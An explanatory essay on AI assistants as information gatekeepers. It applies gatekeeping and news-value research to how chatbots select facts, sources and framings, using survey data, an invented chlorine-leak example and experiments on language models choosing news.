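# AI assistants as information gatekeepers: how they select facts, sources and framings

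## What gatekeeping means and whether it describes an assistant

In communication research, gatekeeping means deciding which of the available information reaches an audience, and in what form. Researchers first applied the term to newspaper editors, who reject most of the material they receive. An AI assistant is a language model product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in conversation, often after searching the web. Someone who asks one about a strike or an election gets a few hundred words drawn from a handful of pages, when there may be hundreds of articles on the subject.

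Many people now get information from AI assistants. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of people in nine countries. Felix Simon (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

The term "gatekeeping" may not fit AI assistants. An assistant answers its users' questions and may rely on a search engine for the first selection of sources, while a newspaper editor does neither. The concept began as an account of how food reaches the dinner table, and returning to that account helps show how much these differences matter.

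### Groceries and wire copy

The psychologist Kurt Lewin studied why people eat what they do in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943). His staff interviewed 107 housewives in a midwestern American town of about 60,000. He reasoned that families eat most of the food that reaches the table, so he set out to explain how it gets there. Food moves step by step through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning. At each step someone lets it through or keeps it out, and Lewin called that person the gatekeeper. In his sample the wife controlled every channel except the garden, so to explain a family's dinner, researchers had to study her budget, her values and her idea of what counted as "food for us".

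Lewin noticed that the forces at a gate can reverse once an item is through. The price of an expensive cut of meat discourages a housewife from buying it, but after she buys it, the same price makes her take care that nobody wastes it. He also noticed that many options never come up for a decision. Some people eat live grasshoppers, for example, but an Iowa housewife never considers them, so she never has to reject them.

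David Manning White applied the idea to a newsroom in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964). He studied the wire editor of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, chose the national and international news for the front page. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates saved every dispatch he didn't use, and once the pages were made up each night, he wrote on each one why he had rejected it. Three news agencies sent around 12,000 column inches of copy that week, and he printed 1,297, about a tenth.

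White sorted the notes into two groups. In 423 cases Mr. Gates had judged the event not worth reporting, with remarks such as "not interesting", "propaganda" and, on one dispatch, "He's too Red". The other 910 notes concern the choice among reports. In 221 he wrote that he would use the piece if he had space, in 168 he wrote only "no space", and in 172 he put the story off for a later version. White concluded that news selection is highly subjective, but his counts only partly support this. Two-thirds of the notes are about room, timing, distance or duplication, and the later in the evening a story arrived, the more likely Mr. Gates was to reject it for lack of space. (A "no space" note still reflects a judgement, since another story got the space.) When Walter Gieber studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956, he found that they were passive and made no truly critical examination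 of what the agencies sent.

Mr. Gates told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but by White's figures he printed 301 of the 4,171 inches he received, or 7%, the lowest rate of the thirteen categories White measured. Science had the highest rate, at 31% (63 of 205 inches). Human interest still filled more of his pages than any other category because so much of it came in. So a gatekeeper's description of their own taste is weak evidence of how they select, and counting what was printed reveals little without also counting what arrived. Researchers call the count of what arrived a baseline, meaning the distribution of events, sources or views with which they compare a selection before calling it biased. Most disputes over bias in assistants are about the baseline.

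### Influences beyond the editor

One editor's prejudices cannot explain the news on their own. In a 1991 book, Pamela Shoemaker and Stephen Reese arranged the influences on media content into five levels. In the University of Texas interview *Mediating the Message*, Reese begins with the individual level, which covers the communicator's characteristics, and moves outward to routines, the most immediate constraints on the work, such as Mr. Gates's deadline and page size. The third level is the organisation, including its policies and owner. The fourth is social institutions, including advertisers, regulators and the sources on whom reporters depend. The outermost level is the social system, which consists of shared values and the economic and political order in which the other levels operate. According to the teaching slides *Hierarchy of Influences Model*, the model does not rank one level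 above another, and factors can act alone or together.

Which level matters most is an empirical question, and at least one test suggests it is not the individual level. In 2001, Shoemaker and three colleagues studied coverage of bills in the US Congress. They collected journalists' personal characteristics, including education, ideology and voting, and had editors rate how newsworthy each bill was. Only newsworthiness predicted how much coverage a bill got.

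Karine Barzilai-Nahon widened the theory again in 2008 to cover networks in which information doesn't follow a single path from event to reader. In this framework, gatekeeping includes adding, withholding, repeating, timing and reshaping material, as well as accepting and rejecting it. Barzilai-Nahon also separates the gatekeeping mechanism, which is a tool or method, from the gatekeeper, which is a person, organisation or government with discretion over its use. The framework calls the people on the receiving end the "gated". How much power they have depends on their political power over the gatekeeper, their ability to produce information themselves, their relationship with the gatekeeper, and the alternatives open to them.

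Gatekeeping is easy to confuse with agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed in 1972, is the effect of coverage on how important people think an issue is, whatever their opinion of it. Framing, in Robert Entman's 1993 account, means stressing some aspects of an issue to suggest a cause, a judgement or a remedy. *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Dan Valeriu Voinea, 2025) treats all three as foundations for studying automated news selection. In practice they overlap, since leaving out a cause is also a way of framing, but they call for different evidence. A researcher can show gatekeeping by comparing the source material with the output, and can study framing by analysing the output itself. Agenda-setting can't be shown from texts, because it is an effect on what readers think.

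### From a question to an answer

An assistant's answer about the news depends both on decisions made over months and on what happens in the seconds after a user sends a question.

The earliest stage is pretraining, in which developers have a model predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. They adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce its average error, usually measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The resulting model gives common claims and phrasings a higher probability than rare ones. It also has no information about events that happened after the text was collected.

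In the next stage, preference training, people or models standing in for them compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In a common version, the developers fit a score r to those choices, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore wins about 73% of the time. The developers then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. If raters like short answers that sound settled, facts that complicate the picture become less likely to appear, even though nobody wrote a rule against them. Voinea makes the same point about automated systems in general, arguing that the objectives engineers set work as selection criteria, much as news values do for an editor.

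The system prompt adds standing instructions from the developer or operator, which the trained model reads before the user's question. It may set the length of answers or name kinds of source to prefer. If the product searches the web, the model responds to the question by writing one or more search queries in its own words. A search tool then returns a ranked list of documents, often only as extracts or summaries. The model generates its answer from that list and from what it retains from pretraining, and this step determines which documents the answer relies on and which facts it includes.

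Suppose that chlorine leaks from a water works one night in Harwick, an invented port town. By the next evening news sites have published 200 articles about it. Pool them, strike out the repeats, and 40 distinct facts remain. They include the hour of the leak, three injured workers, 900 people who had to leave their homes, a failed valve, a 50-minute delay before the siren, and a fine the operator had paid a year earlier over that very valve. A user asks an assistant what happened in Harwick. With made-up but unremarkable numbers, the answer takes shape like this:

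| Stage | Articles left | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| Published coverage | 200 | 40 |
| Retrieval | 10 | 28 |
| Choice among results | 3 | 17 |
| Composition | 3 | 6 |

The user learns 6 of the 40 facts, or 15%, which is close to Mr. Gates's tenth. Retrieval lost 12 facts, the choice among results 11, and composition another 11. The remedy for a missing fact, such as the fine, depends on the stage at which it was lost. A better search index doesn't help if the fact was in the retrieved text but was left out of the answer.

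An assistant that picks six facts from forty about Harwick has 3,838,380 possible selections, and every one gives an accurate answer. An answer with the hour, the injuries, the evacuation, the valve, the operator's apology and the all-clear makes Harwick look like an accident, but replacing the apology and the all-clear with the fine and the late siren makes it look like negligence. A fact-checker would pass both answers, so the large body of research on the accuracy of assistants leaves most of the gatekeeping question open.

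Lewin's two observations apply to assistants surprisingly well. An article on a site that blocks the search tool is like Lewin's grasshopper. No step rejects it, because it is never considered. The forces also reverse, as Lewin described. Before retrieval, the limit of ten results keeps nearly everything out. After retrieval, an instruction to cite three sources works in an article's favour, and its chance of being cited rises from 3 in 200 to 3 in 10.

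Shoemaker and Reese's levels fit more loosely. The model's learned tendencies correspond roughly to the editor's character. Search tools and length limits are routines, and the system prompt is organisational policy. Publishers and governments put outside pressure on the company, as they do on newspapers. The comparison works less well at the individual level. Mr. Gates was one of several hundred wire editors, and some of their different dislikes would have cancelled out across the country. A single model answers millions of people with the same quirks every time.

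### Is there a choice, and whose is it?

Calling an assistant a gatekeeper implies several claims, some easier to defend than others. The easiest is that more material is available than an answer can show. The chatbots built for *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (Jiangen He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) give an idea of the real proportions. They could run up to three searches per round of conversation, each returning up to 25 results, so one reply could draw on as many as 75 summaries. The system prompt limited replies to under 300 words and asked for at least three sources. The claim fails only for questions with one short answer, such as the score of a football match.

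It's harder to show that the selector shapes the answer, rather than the question alone, because an assistant responds to a request, whereas an editor sends news to people who haven't asked for it. The user's request usually sets the topic, but it does much less to determine the facts, since all 3.8 million answers fit "what happened in Harwick?" equally well. Some requests hardly set even the topic. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 35% of people who use chatbots for news say they use them to get the latest news, which leaves the choice of events to the assistant as well.

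Unlike newspaper readers, chatbot users can ask follow-up questions. In the same survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they do so, making it the most common use. In Barzilai-Nahon's terms, the gated have an unusually direct relationship with the gatekeeper. But follow-up questions help only when users know what to ask. A reader who has never heard of the fine has no particular reason to ask whether the operator had been in trouble before.

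Keeping the question the same and changing the selector would settle the matter, and He and colleagues came close to doing this. They built two chatbots to check political headlines, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the same search tool for both. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, and the other only right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Across two studies, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80% to 86%. For false headlines, the ranges were 90% to 91% and 85% to 91%, respectively. Tests with one fixed prompt, run before the studies, gave similar accuracy, so differences in what participants typed are unlikely to explain the results.

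So changing the configuration changed the answers. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the outlets, because each system prompt also told the model to take on a left-leaning or right-leaning ideology. The gap is also modest, and probably smaller than the choice of outlets alone would have made it, since both bots were told to include a fact-checking source such as Snopes where they could.

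An assistant can be called a gatekeeper even when it relies on a search engine, if "assistant" means the whole product, including search. Some would object that the search engine does the selecting, and for Harwick this objection has real force. Retrieval removed 190 of the 200 articles before the model began its answer. But the model had written the search query, and 22 of the 34 missing facts were lost after retrieval. In the experiment, the researchers, as operators, restricted the search tool to either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets. The language model therefore isn't to blame for everything in an answer.

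A more philosophical doubt goes back to Lewin who, as White reports him, said that a gate runs either on impartial rules or under a gatekeeper with the power to decide. An assistant fits neither description well. Although it is software, it doesn't run on rules in this sense, which can be stated beforehand, such as "no story over twenty lines". No engineer can say beforehand which six facts about Harwick it will give, and nobody at the company decides case by case. In Barzilai-Nahon's terms, which fit better than Lewin's, the assistant is the mechanism and the company that trains and configures it is the gatekeeper. The company has discretion over the mechanism's tendencies but very little over single answers. Voinea likewise places the power with whoever designs and sets up the system. The assistant can still be called a gatekeeper for short, as long as nobody takes this to mean that it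 holds personal grudges as Mr. Gates did.

### What the answer does to the reader

Gatekeeping matters only if the information selected affects the people who receive it. The chatbot experiment provides data on this from 705 American adults. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, had at least one exchange with a chatbot about each, and then rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used both bots in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it throughout.

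| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines changed people's trust about as much as correct ones did, so the changes can't be explained simply by people drifting towards the truth when they rate a headline a second time. Even a verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, although in the second study trust in true headlines rose slightly after it.

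He and colleagues found that readers mostly did not discount a bot from the other political side. Perceived political distance from the bot made a difference only in the first study, and only for true headlines that were uncongenial to the reader. In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People seem to prefer a selector that shares their politics when they have a choice, but to give much the same credit to one that doesn't.

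The experiment does not fully support the gatekeeping claim, because every answer opened with a verdict, which may have caused most of the effect. A reader persuaded by the word "false" has not necessarily responded to the choice of facts that followed. Participants also had to consult the bot and gave their new rating immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasts. The results do show that people accept an assistant's answer on a political matter readily enough that a bad selection of facts could mislead them. The effect of an undisclosed omission in an answer without a verdict is a separate question and harder to study.

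### Whether readers look elsewhere

An assistant's choices matter much less if readers check its answers against other sources, and surveys from 2026 suggest that most people who use chatbots for news do have other sources. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Joanne Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August in which 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. But 65% never do, and only 1% prefer to get their news that way. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found a similar pattern internationally. Its chapter on chatbots reports that weekly use for news has risen from 7% to 10%, with 1% calling AI their main source. Use is highest among people who follow the news most closely, at 18%, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day.

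The survey does not support the claim that chatbot users seldom open the sources an answer cites. In the same chapter, only 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But those are shares of all respondents, and only 9% of respondents in those 27 markets use chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that roughly four in ten of those users always or often click through. The true rate is probably lower, because the answers are self-reported and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are.

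The evidence is stronger for the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. Search engines produce these through much the same steps as an assistant's answer, though without a conversation, and people see them without looking for an assistant. Kirsten Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 59% of US adults say they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. There is also data on behaviour. Anna Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed Google use in March 2025 and found that people who saw a summary clicked on links to other websites less than people who didn't. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of search that trigger a summary, since a question with a quick answer needs no click. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*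 reports that publishers' traffic from Google search fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, though summaries are only one possible cause. Google also switches the summaries off for some searches on breaking news, which limits their reach on the subjects where a newspaper's front page used to matter most.

There is also evidence that people do look elsewhere. Sawyer Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that seven in ten US adults get news through search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. But search results increasingly have an AI summary at the top, so a reader who goes to check one AI's selection may well begin with another's. Simon also reports that people who use AI for information say they now use search engines less, by a wider margin than they have cut back on news.

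Users' reasons for using AI don't suggest that they check its answers much either. Simon reports that 64% use it because the answer comes faster and more easily, and only 21% because they find it more reliable than other sources, yet 72% of those who used it for news trusted what they got. That trust seems odd given Haner's American figures, in which 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

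The claim that readers seldom look elsewhere is doubtful for chatbots and more plausible for search summaries. It was never quite true of newspapers. White mentions the local radio station and the big-city papers that came into Mr. Gates's town, and nobody has taken them as proof that Mr. Gates wasn't a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper has less power when readers have more alternatives, but is still a gatekeeper.

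### The newsroom got there first

The most important objection is that newsrooms have already chosen what to report. Nearly everything an assistant can retrieve about Harwick is there because a reporter thought it worth writing down. The 40 facts were selected from a much larger number, and if they lean towards casualties and official statements, an answer that samples them fairly will too.

A gatekeeper can select from material that others have already filtered. Mr. Gates, the wire editor in White's study, saw a dispatch only after a reporter, a rewrite man, a bureau chief and the agencies' regional editors had let it through. White thought him in many respects the most important of these gatekeepers, because a rejection at the last gate undoes the work of everyone before it. An assistant also selects from what earlier gatekeepers let through, one stage later than Mr. Gates. *Rationalisation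 of the news* (Simon, 2025), which draws on 143 interviews at 34 publishers in Britain, the United States and Germany, found that news organisations use AI in every part of their own gatekeeping. An assistant may therefore be selecting from coverage that other AI systems helped to select.

The objection does show that a slanted answer doesn't prove the assistant itself is slanted. The assistant might be like the wire editors Gieber found in Wisconsin, who printed whatever the agencies sent and added little of their own. Google News offers some precedent. Voinea cites a 2019 study in which Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis found that it recommended largely the same mainstream outlets to different users, and so reproduced the industry's existing order more than it disturbed it. To tell a passive gatekeeper from an active one, a researcher has to know what journalists consider worth reporting,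 then check whether an assistant given the same material leaves out the same things.

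## How news values decide which events and facts are told

A news value is a property of an event, such as conflict or closeness to the audience, that makes journalists more likely to report it. Editors mostly choose stories by intuition, and researchers have tried to list the properties that guide them. Researchers can compare an assistant's choices with such a list. The best-known lists derive from one article about foreign news in four Norwegian papers.

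### Twelve factors

In *The Structure of Foreign News*, the peace researchers Galtung and Ruge (1965) compared the world to a radio dial with every station broadcasting at once. Listeners can't take in everything, so they stop at signals that are strong, clear and familiar. Galtung and Ruge derived eight factors from this comparison and expected them to work much the same way in any culture. They added four more, listed last in the table, that they thought were important at least in the north-western part of the world.

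| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds between two issues of the paper, as a murder does and the building of a dam doesn't |
| Threshold | it is big enough, or grows suddenly |
| Unambiguity | it has one clear meaning |
| Meaningfulness | it happens among people culturally close to the audience, or has consequences for them |
| Consonance | it matches what journalists expect or want |
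| Unexpectedness | it is rare or surprising |
| Continuity | it belongs to a story already in the news |
| Composition | it balances the rest of the page or bulletin |
| Elite nations | it involves powerful countries |
| Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
| Persons | a reporter can tell it as the act of particular people |
| Negativity | its consequences are bad |

In Galtung and Ruge's account, unexpectedness is compatible with consonance because surprise makes an event more newsworthy among those that already make sense to the audience. An election upset is one example, because people were already waiting for a result. Negativity partly follows from the other factors, so newspapers could fill up with bad news even if no editor preferred it. Raising a person takes years but a fatal accident takes a moment, so bad events fit more easily between two issues of a daily newspaper.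 People also agree more readily on what is bad than on what is good.

Galtung and Ruge expected journalists to pick events that satisfy more of the factors, and then to play up whatever made those events newsworthy, which they called distortion. They also expected selection and distortion to recur at every link in the chain from event to reader. An assistant adds a link to that chain, so if they were right, its answers should be more negative and more about individuals than the articles it draws on.

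Galtung and Ruge gave an event one point for each of the 12 factors it satisfies. Under their additivity hypothesis, a higher score makes coverage more likely. Under their complementarity hypothesis, an event that is low on one factor must be high on another to be reported, so news from a distant country is more often about its president than its bus drivers. They expected events that are low on every factor to go unreported. If an event needs at least six points to be reported, 2,510 of the 4,096 possible combinations of factors qualify, including 924 that score exactly six. Galtung and Ruge thought this variety explained why the public doesn't notice the factors at work.

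Compensation between factors also creates patterns that don't exist in the world. Suppose that half of 100 events involve elite people and half are bad, with no connection between the two. An editor who prints every event with at least one of these properties will print 75 stories. All the printed stories about ordinary people will be bad news, compared with half of those about elite people. A regular reader would conclude that bad events happen more often to ordinary people, although in the full set they are equally common for both groups.

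The article's own evidence is limited. Galtung and Ruge collected 1,262 cuttings about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. One of the ideas they tested was that papers report distant nations mainly through their leaders. In news items about the Congo, 47% mentioned a top Congolese leader and 15% a top Belgian one, while ordinary Belgians appeared slightly more often than ordinary Congolese. Coverage of Cuba fitted the idea less well. Ordinary Americans appeared in only 6% of items and ordinary Cubans in 24%. Galtung and Ruge attributed this to the subject, since nationalising companies produces fewer stories about women and children than open fighting does.

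### Revising the list

In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 stories from three British dailies in March 1999, each the most prominent story on its page. They found unambiguity in 589 of the stories, elite people in 588 and something negative in 454, but composition in only 106.

The exercise mostly showed how hard the factors are to define. Reporters learn to write a clear opening whatever the subject, so even stories about NATO's bombing of Serbia seemed unambiguous, and unambiguity's top score may reflect the writing more than the events. "Elite people" puts the US president in the same category as the Spice Girls. The threshold factor doesn't settle whether 20 deaths in ten road accidents are bigger news than five in one rail crash. Many stories also didn't fit the 1965 scheme, including ones about animals, television and the paper's own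 campaigns. Harcup and O'Neill proposed ten values instead: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's agenda.

Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, tested the new list of news values on ten British papers from November 2014. They found bad news in 442 of 711 lead stories (62%), surprise in 345, entertainment in 332 and good news in 137. The share for bad news was 36% in 1999, but the sample of papers and the definitions had both changed since then, so the rise doesn't show that papers had become gloomier. Harcup and O'Neill then expanded the list to fifteen values, making conflict and drama values of their own and adding exclusive stories, strong pictures or sound, and "shareability", the likelihood that people will pass a story on.

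The same article compares editors' choices with readers'. Of the 25 stories from British news outlets that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014, three (12%) concerned the power elite, compared with 216 of the newspapers' 711 lead stories (about 30%). Bad news was nearly as popular with readers as with editors. Twenty-five stories are too few to support much, but they illustrate that what people want and what editors choose are different targets, and a developer could train an assistant towards either.

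All these counts lack the baseline that White got from Mr. Gates's rejected dispatches. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledged in 2001 that no analysis of published stories can show what the editors rejected or never noticed, and Galtung and Ruge admitted that they had no record of what really happened. Karl Erik Rosengren argued in *International News* in 1974 that most tests of the theory neglected data from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. If a dull story makes the front page, a researcher can say that another factor compensated, and with twelve to choose from, can nearly always find one.

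### Measuring the gate

The political scientist Stuart Soroka supplied a baseline from outside the media in *The Gatekeeping Function* (2012), which treats news and reality as two distributions of information and asks what turns one into the other. Unemployment was his test case, since governments publish the true figure regularly. In its simplest form, the gate for a given kind of event is a ratio:

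gate ratio = (its share of the news) ÷ (its share of events)

Suppose unemployment rises in half of all months and falls in the other half, but 75% of stories about it report a rise. Dividing the share of stories by the share of months gives 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 for rises and 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 for falls, so a rise is three times as likely to be reported. If the same stories appeared during a slump in which unemployment rose in 75% of months and fell in the rest, both ratios would be 1, and rises and falls would be equally likely to be reported.

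The ratios multiply from one stage of selection to the next, which makes them useful for studying assistants. If an assistant draws on the first set of coverage and 75% of its answers report a rise, it has passed on the newsrooms' tilt and added none of its own. If 90% of its answers report a rise, its ratios relative to the coverage are 1.2 and 0.4, so it has added another threefold preference. Across both stages, a rise is then nine times as likely to reach the user. A researcher who compares the answers with news articles will correctly report a tilt of three, and one who compares them with official statistics will correctly report a tilt of nine.

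Counting rises and falls is crude because changes differ in size. Unemployment tends to jump in recessions and then fall slowly, so an editor who cared only about large changes would print more rises without preferring bad news. Comparing whole distributions helps, because a researcher can then compare large rises with large falls. But size doesn't explain all differences in coverage. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Journalists’ Preference for Round Numbers Can Influence Elections*, Gregory Martin describes differences in coverage between American states with unemployment of 5% and 4.9%, even though he calls that 0.1-point gap measurement error. Coverage changes abruptly at the round number, which an average ratio would hide.

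Two later works by Soroka build on the idea. *Negativity in Democratic Politics* (2014) notes that nearly everyone agrees the media lean negative, but few people had measured by how much. In *Negativity and Misinformation*, Soroka and Wlezien (2026) compare more than 20 years of transcripts from six American broadcasters with unemployment data. They suggest that a negative bias explains much of the long-standing inaccuracy in news coverage. If they are right, an assistant that summarises such coverage accurately could still give its users a false picture of the economy.

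The method works best where someone keeps an independent count, as statistical offices do for jobs and prices. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a newspaper's entire front page, because there is no complete record of a day's events.

### A question instead of a front page

Some news values make little sense for an AI assistant. It doesn't publish daily, so it has no reason of its own to favor a sudden event, such as a murder, over a slow one, such as the building of a dam. It also has no scoops to protect, and a good photograph adds nothing to a text answer. These values can still affect its answers through the news articles it retrieves. If newspapers covered only the dam's opening, the years of construction will be missing from the search results too.

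Other news values take a different form in assistants. Continuity helps a running story in a newspaper because reporters are already on the spot and readers know the background. The closest equivalent for an assistant is that its search tool can find many pages about a running story. Closeness is harder to apply to assistants. The editor of a Norwegian paper knows that the readers are in Norway, but an assistant may know a user's city or only the language of the question, and a question in English could come from many countries.

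How far the other news values apply depends on the question. A user who asks "What happened today?" leaves the assistant to choose the events, much as an editor fills a page, so nearly all the values are relevant, even composition if the answer has room for only five events. A user who asks "What happened in Harwick?", the question about the invented chlorine leak, has already chosen the event. Magnitude and elite nations then no longer affect the selection, but negativity and the preference for persons can still favour some facts over others. The assistant may give the three injured workers priority over the all-clear, and the operator's chief executive priority over the inspection system that allowed a faulty valve.

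A good result on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. An assistant could choose a balanced set of events and tell each through its most alarming details, or cover only one kind of event without any slant in its wording. *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily people overlook the choice of events. The study used software to sort about 350,000 social media posts on vaccines, published by Italian news sources from 2016 to 2021, by the kind of event (adverse, neutral or positive) and separately by stance towards vaccination. Fact-checking organisations' reliability ratings closely tracked the sources' stance but were much worse at separating sources by the events they chose.

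Their index counts an outlet as balanced when it is equally inclined to report good and bad vaccine events, whatever the true mix was. It can therefore rank outlets against one another, but it can't show which came closest to reality.

For assistants, the choice of facts is easier to measure than the choice of events, because a researcher can collect every article on Harwick and list the 40 facts, but nobody can list all the day's events. Researchers still need many answers on many events to tell a preference from luck. If 20 of the 40 facts are bad news, an assistant drawing six at random would include five or more bad ones about 9% of the time.

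### Models in the editor's chair

The most direct tests ask a model to choose stories from a list, as an editor would. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) told eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3, to act as assignment editor for a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, a model read 20 invented missing-person cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers drew the cases from a pool of 40 and assigned race and gender at random. Because they had written the list, they knew exactly which cases the model could choose from, which researchers cannot know when they study a real newsroom.

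American news media have often given missing white women far more attention than other missing people, which the journalist Gwen Ifill called "missing white woman syndrome". But when the cases were labelled "Black" or "white", seven of the eight models chose Black people more often, GPT-4o by about two to one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the two groups almost equally. In the trials with four labels, most models chose Black cases most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian cases.

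When the researchers replaced the labels with names that Americans associate with particular groups, most of the difference disappeared. It came back when they gave both the name and the label, which is probably closest to a real police notice. So the models responded strongly to explicit labels but only weakly to names, which a human editor might well react to. Long and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to prevent bias went too far, but their experiment can't confirm that.

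The models did resemble the old newsroom pattern on gender. About 60% of the people they chose were female, from lists that were half female, so a woman or girl was 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a man or boy. Long and colleagues hesitate to call this a bias because women may face a higher risk of violence.

The models differed more from editors over foul play, which is common in the missing-person cases that become famous. None of the eight gave much priority to cases that hinted at it, and these cases made up about the same share of the models' choices as of the list. The hints were faint, however, such as a quarrel before the disappearance or a child's bicycle left on its usual route. A plainer sign of violence might have produced a different result.

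The models also disagreed with one another. Children made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selections and about 25% of o3-mini's. Claude also chose elderly people about 15% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did. Developers have since replaced these models, so these particular preferences may be gone. But the models differed widely even though all eight had the same instructions. This suggests that AI assistants in 2025, like newspapers, varied in their news judgement, and that a user who switched assistants could have received a different selection of news.

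The study's setup limits what these findings show about ordinary use. Long and colleagues asked models for an editor's decision and gave them journalistic criteria, so they measured how models act as editors. Someone who types "any news on missing people in Phoenix?" hasn't asked for an editorial decision, and the answer also depends on what the search tool finds.

### Rating leads

Unlike the first experiment, a second one also had people do the task. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) wanted a filter for a reporter who covers how newsrooms use generative AI. They wrote a prompt based on four news values (timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal) and gave it to five OpenAI models. Three of the researchers had picked out 75 examples of newsrooms using AI from 20 trade articles and scored each for newsworthiness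 from 1 to 5.

The models first had to find the examples. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of the 75, but GPT-4o missed 24, so it never rated them. The models' ratings agreed only loosely with the human ones, with correlations with the average human score ranging from 0.23 to 0.52. Between 72% and 92% of each model's ratings came within a point of that average, but this is easy on a five-point scale, because a rater who always answers "3" will be within a point of every item that people put between 2 and 4. By squared error, all five models did worse than a rater who gave every item the overall human mean, mainly because they scored too generously.

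The human raters agreed little about what was newsworthy, even though they work together and had discussed the criteria. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.03 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model therefore can't match "human judgement" here in any precise sense.

Hagar and colleagues then ran the filter with o3 for a week, during which it extracted 274 examples from 89 articles. One of the researchers, who reports on the subject, scored a random 20 of them. The average scores were close, at 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but the two were within a point of each other on fewer than half of the items. The items that o3 scored higher than the reporter did were vague, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and might have become interesting with more reporting. When o3 gave the lower score, it seemed to undervalue practical effects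 relative to technical novelty. In news-value terms, o3 responded to surprise and gave too little weight to magnitude and clarity. This is one reporter's view of a few items on a single beat, and an assistant answering a question about a flood may not behave the same way. The filter also found three leads that were new to the reporter and that both the reporter and the model rated highly.

Editors' choices may be more regular than those low agreement scores suggest, at least within one newsroom. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected over 363,000 snapshots of news homepages and trained small language models to predict which of two articles the editors had made more prominent. For the amount of space an article got on the *New York Times* homepage, the best model reached an F1 score of 93 out of 100, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers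 also report that the right-wing site Breitbart and the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* have surprisingly similar priorities, but this finding depends on a Breitbart model that scored only 23. Homepages could still serve as a benchmark for assistants, since they record thousands of real editorial decisions alongside the competing articles.

### Details that survive a retelling

Long's and Hagar's experiments concern which stories or leads to pursue. Evidence on the choice of facts within a story goes back to 2023, when Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield adapted an old psychology method that works like the game of telephone. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and researchers note which details last. Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the people with an early version of ChatGPT, which they had summarise a story and then summarise its own summary.

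Five experiments gave ChatGPT texts from earlier studies of humans, so that the results could be compared. ChatGPT kept much the same details as people do. It kept negative details more than positive ones, and social information more than other kinds. It also tended to keep details that involved threats, fitted gender stereotypes or broke the ordinary rules of biology. Negativity is on Galtung and Ruge's list, and the social details are close to their preference for persons. The result also fits their prediction that selection repeats at every link in the chain.

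Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiment is old for this field, and a current model might not give the same result. They had ChatGPT shorten one text with no reader in mind, whereas an assistant with search works from several articles to answer a user's question. But shortening is a large part of what an assistant does with search results, and now that newsrooms use AI themselves, an assistant may summarize text that is already an AI summary.

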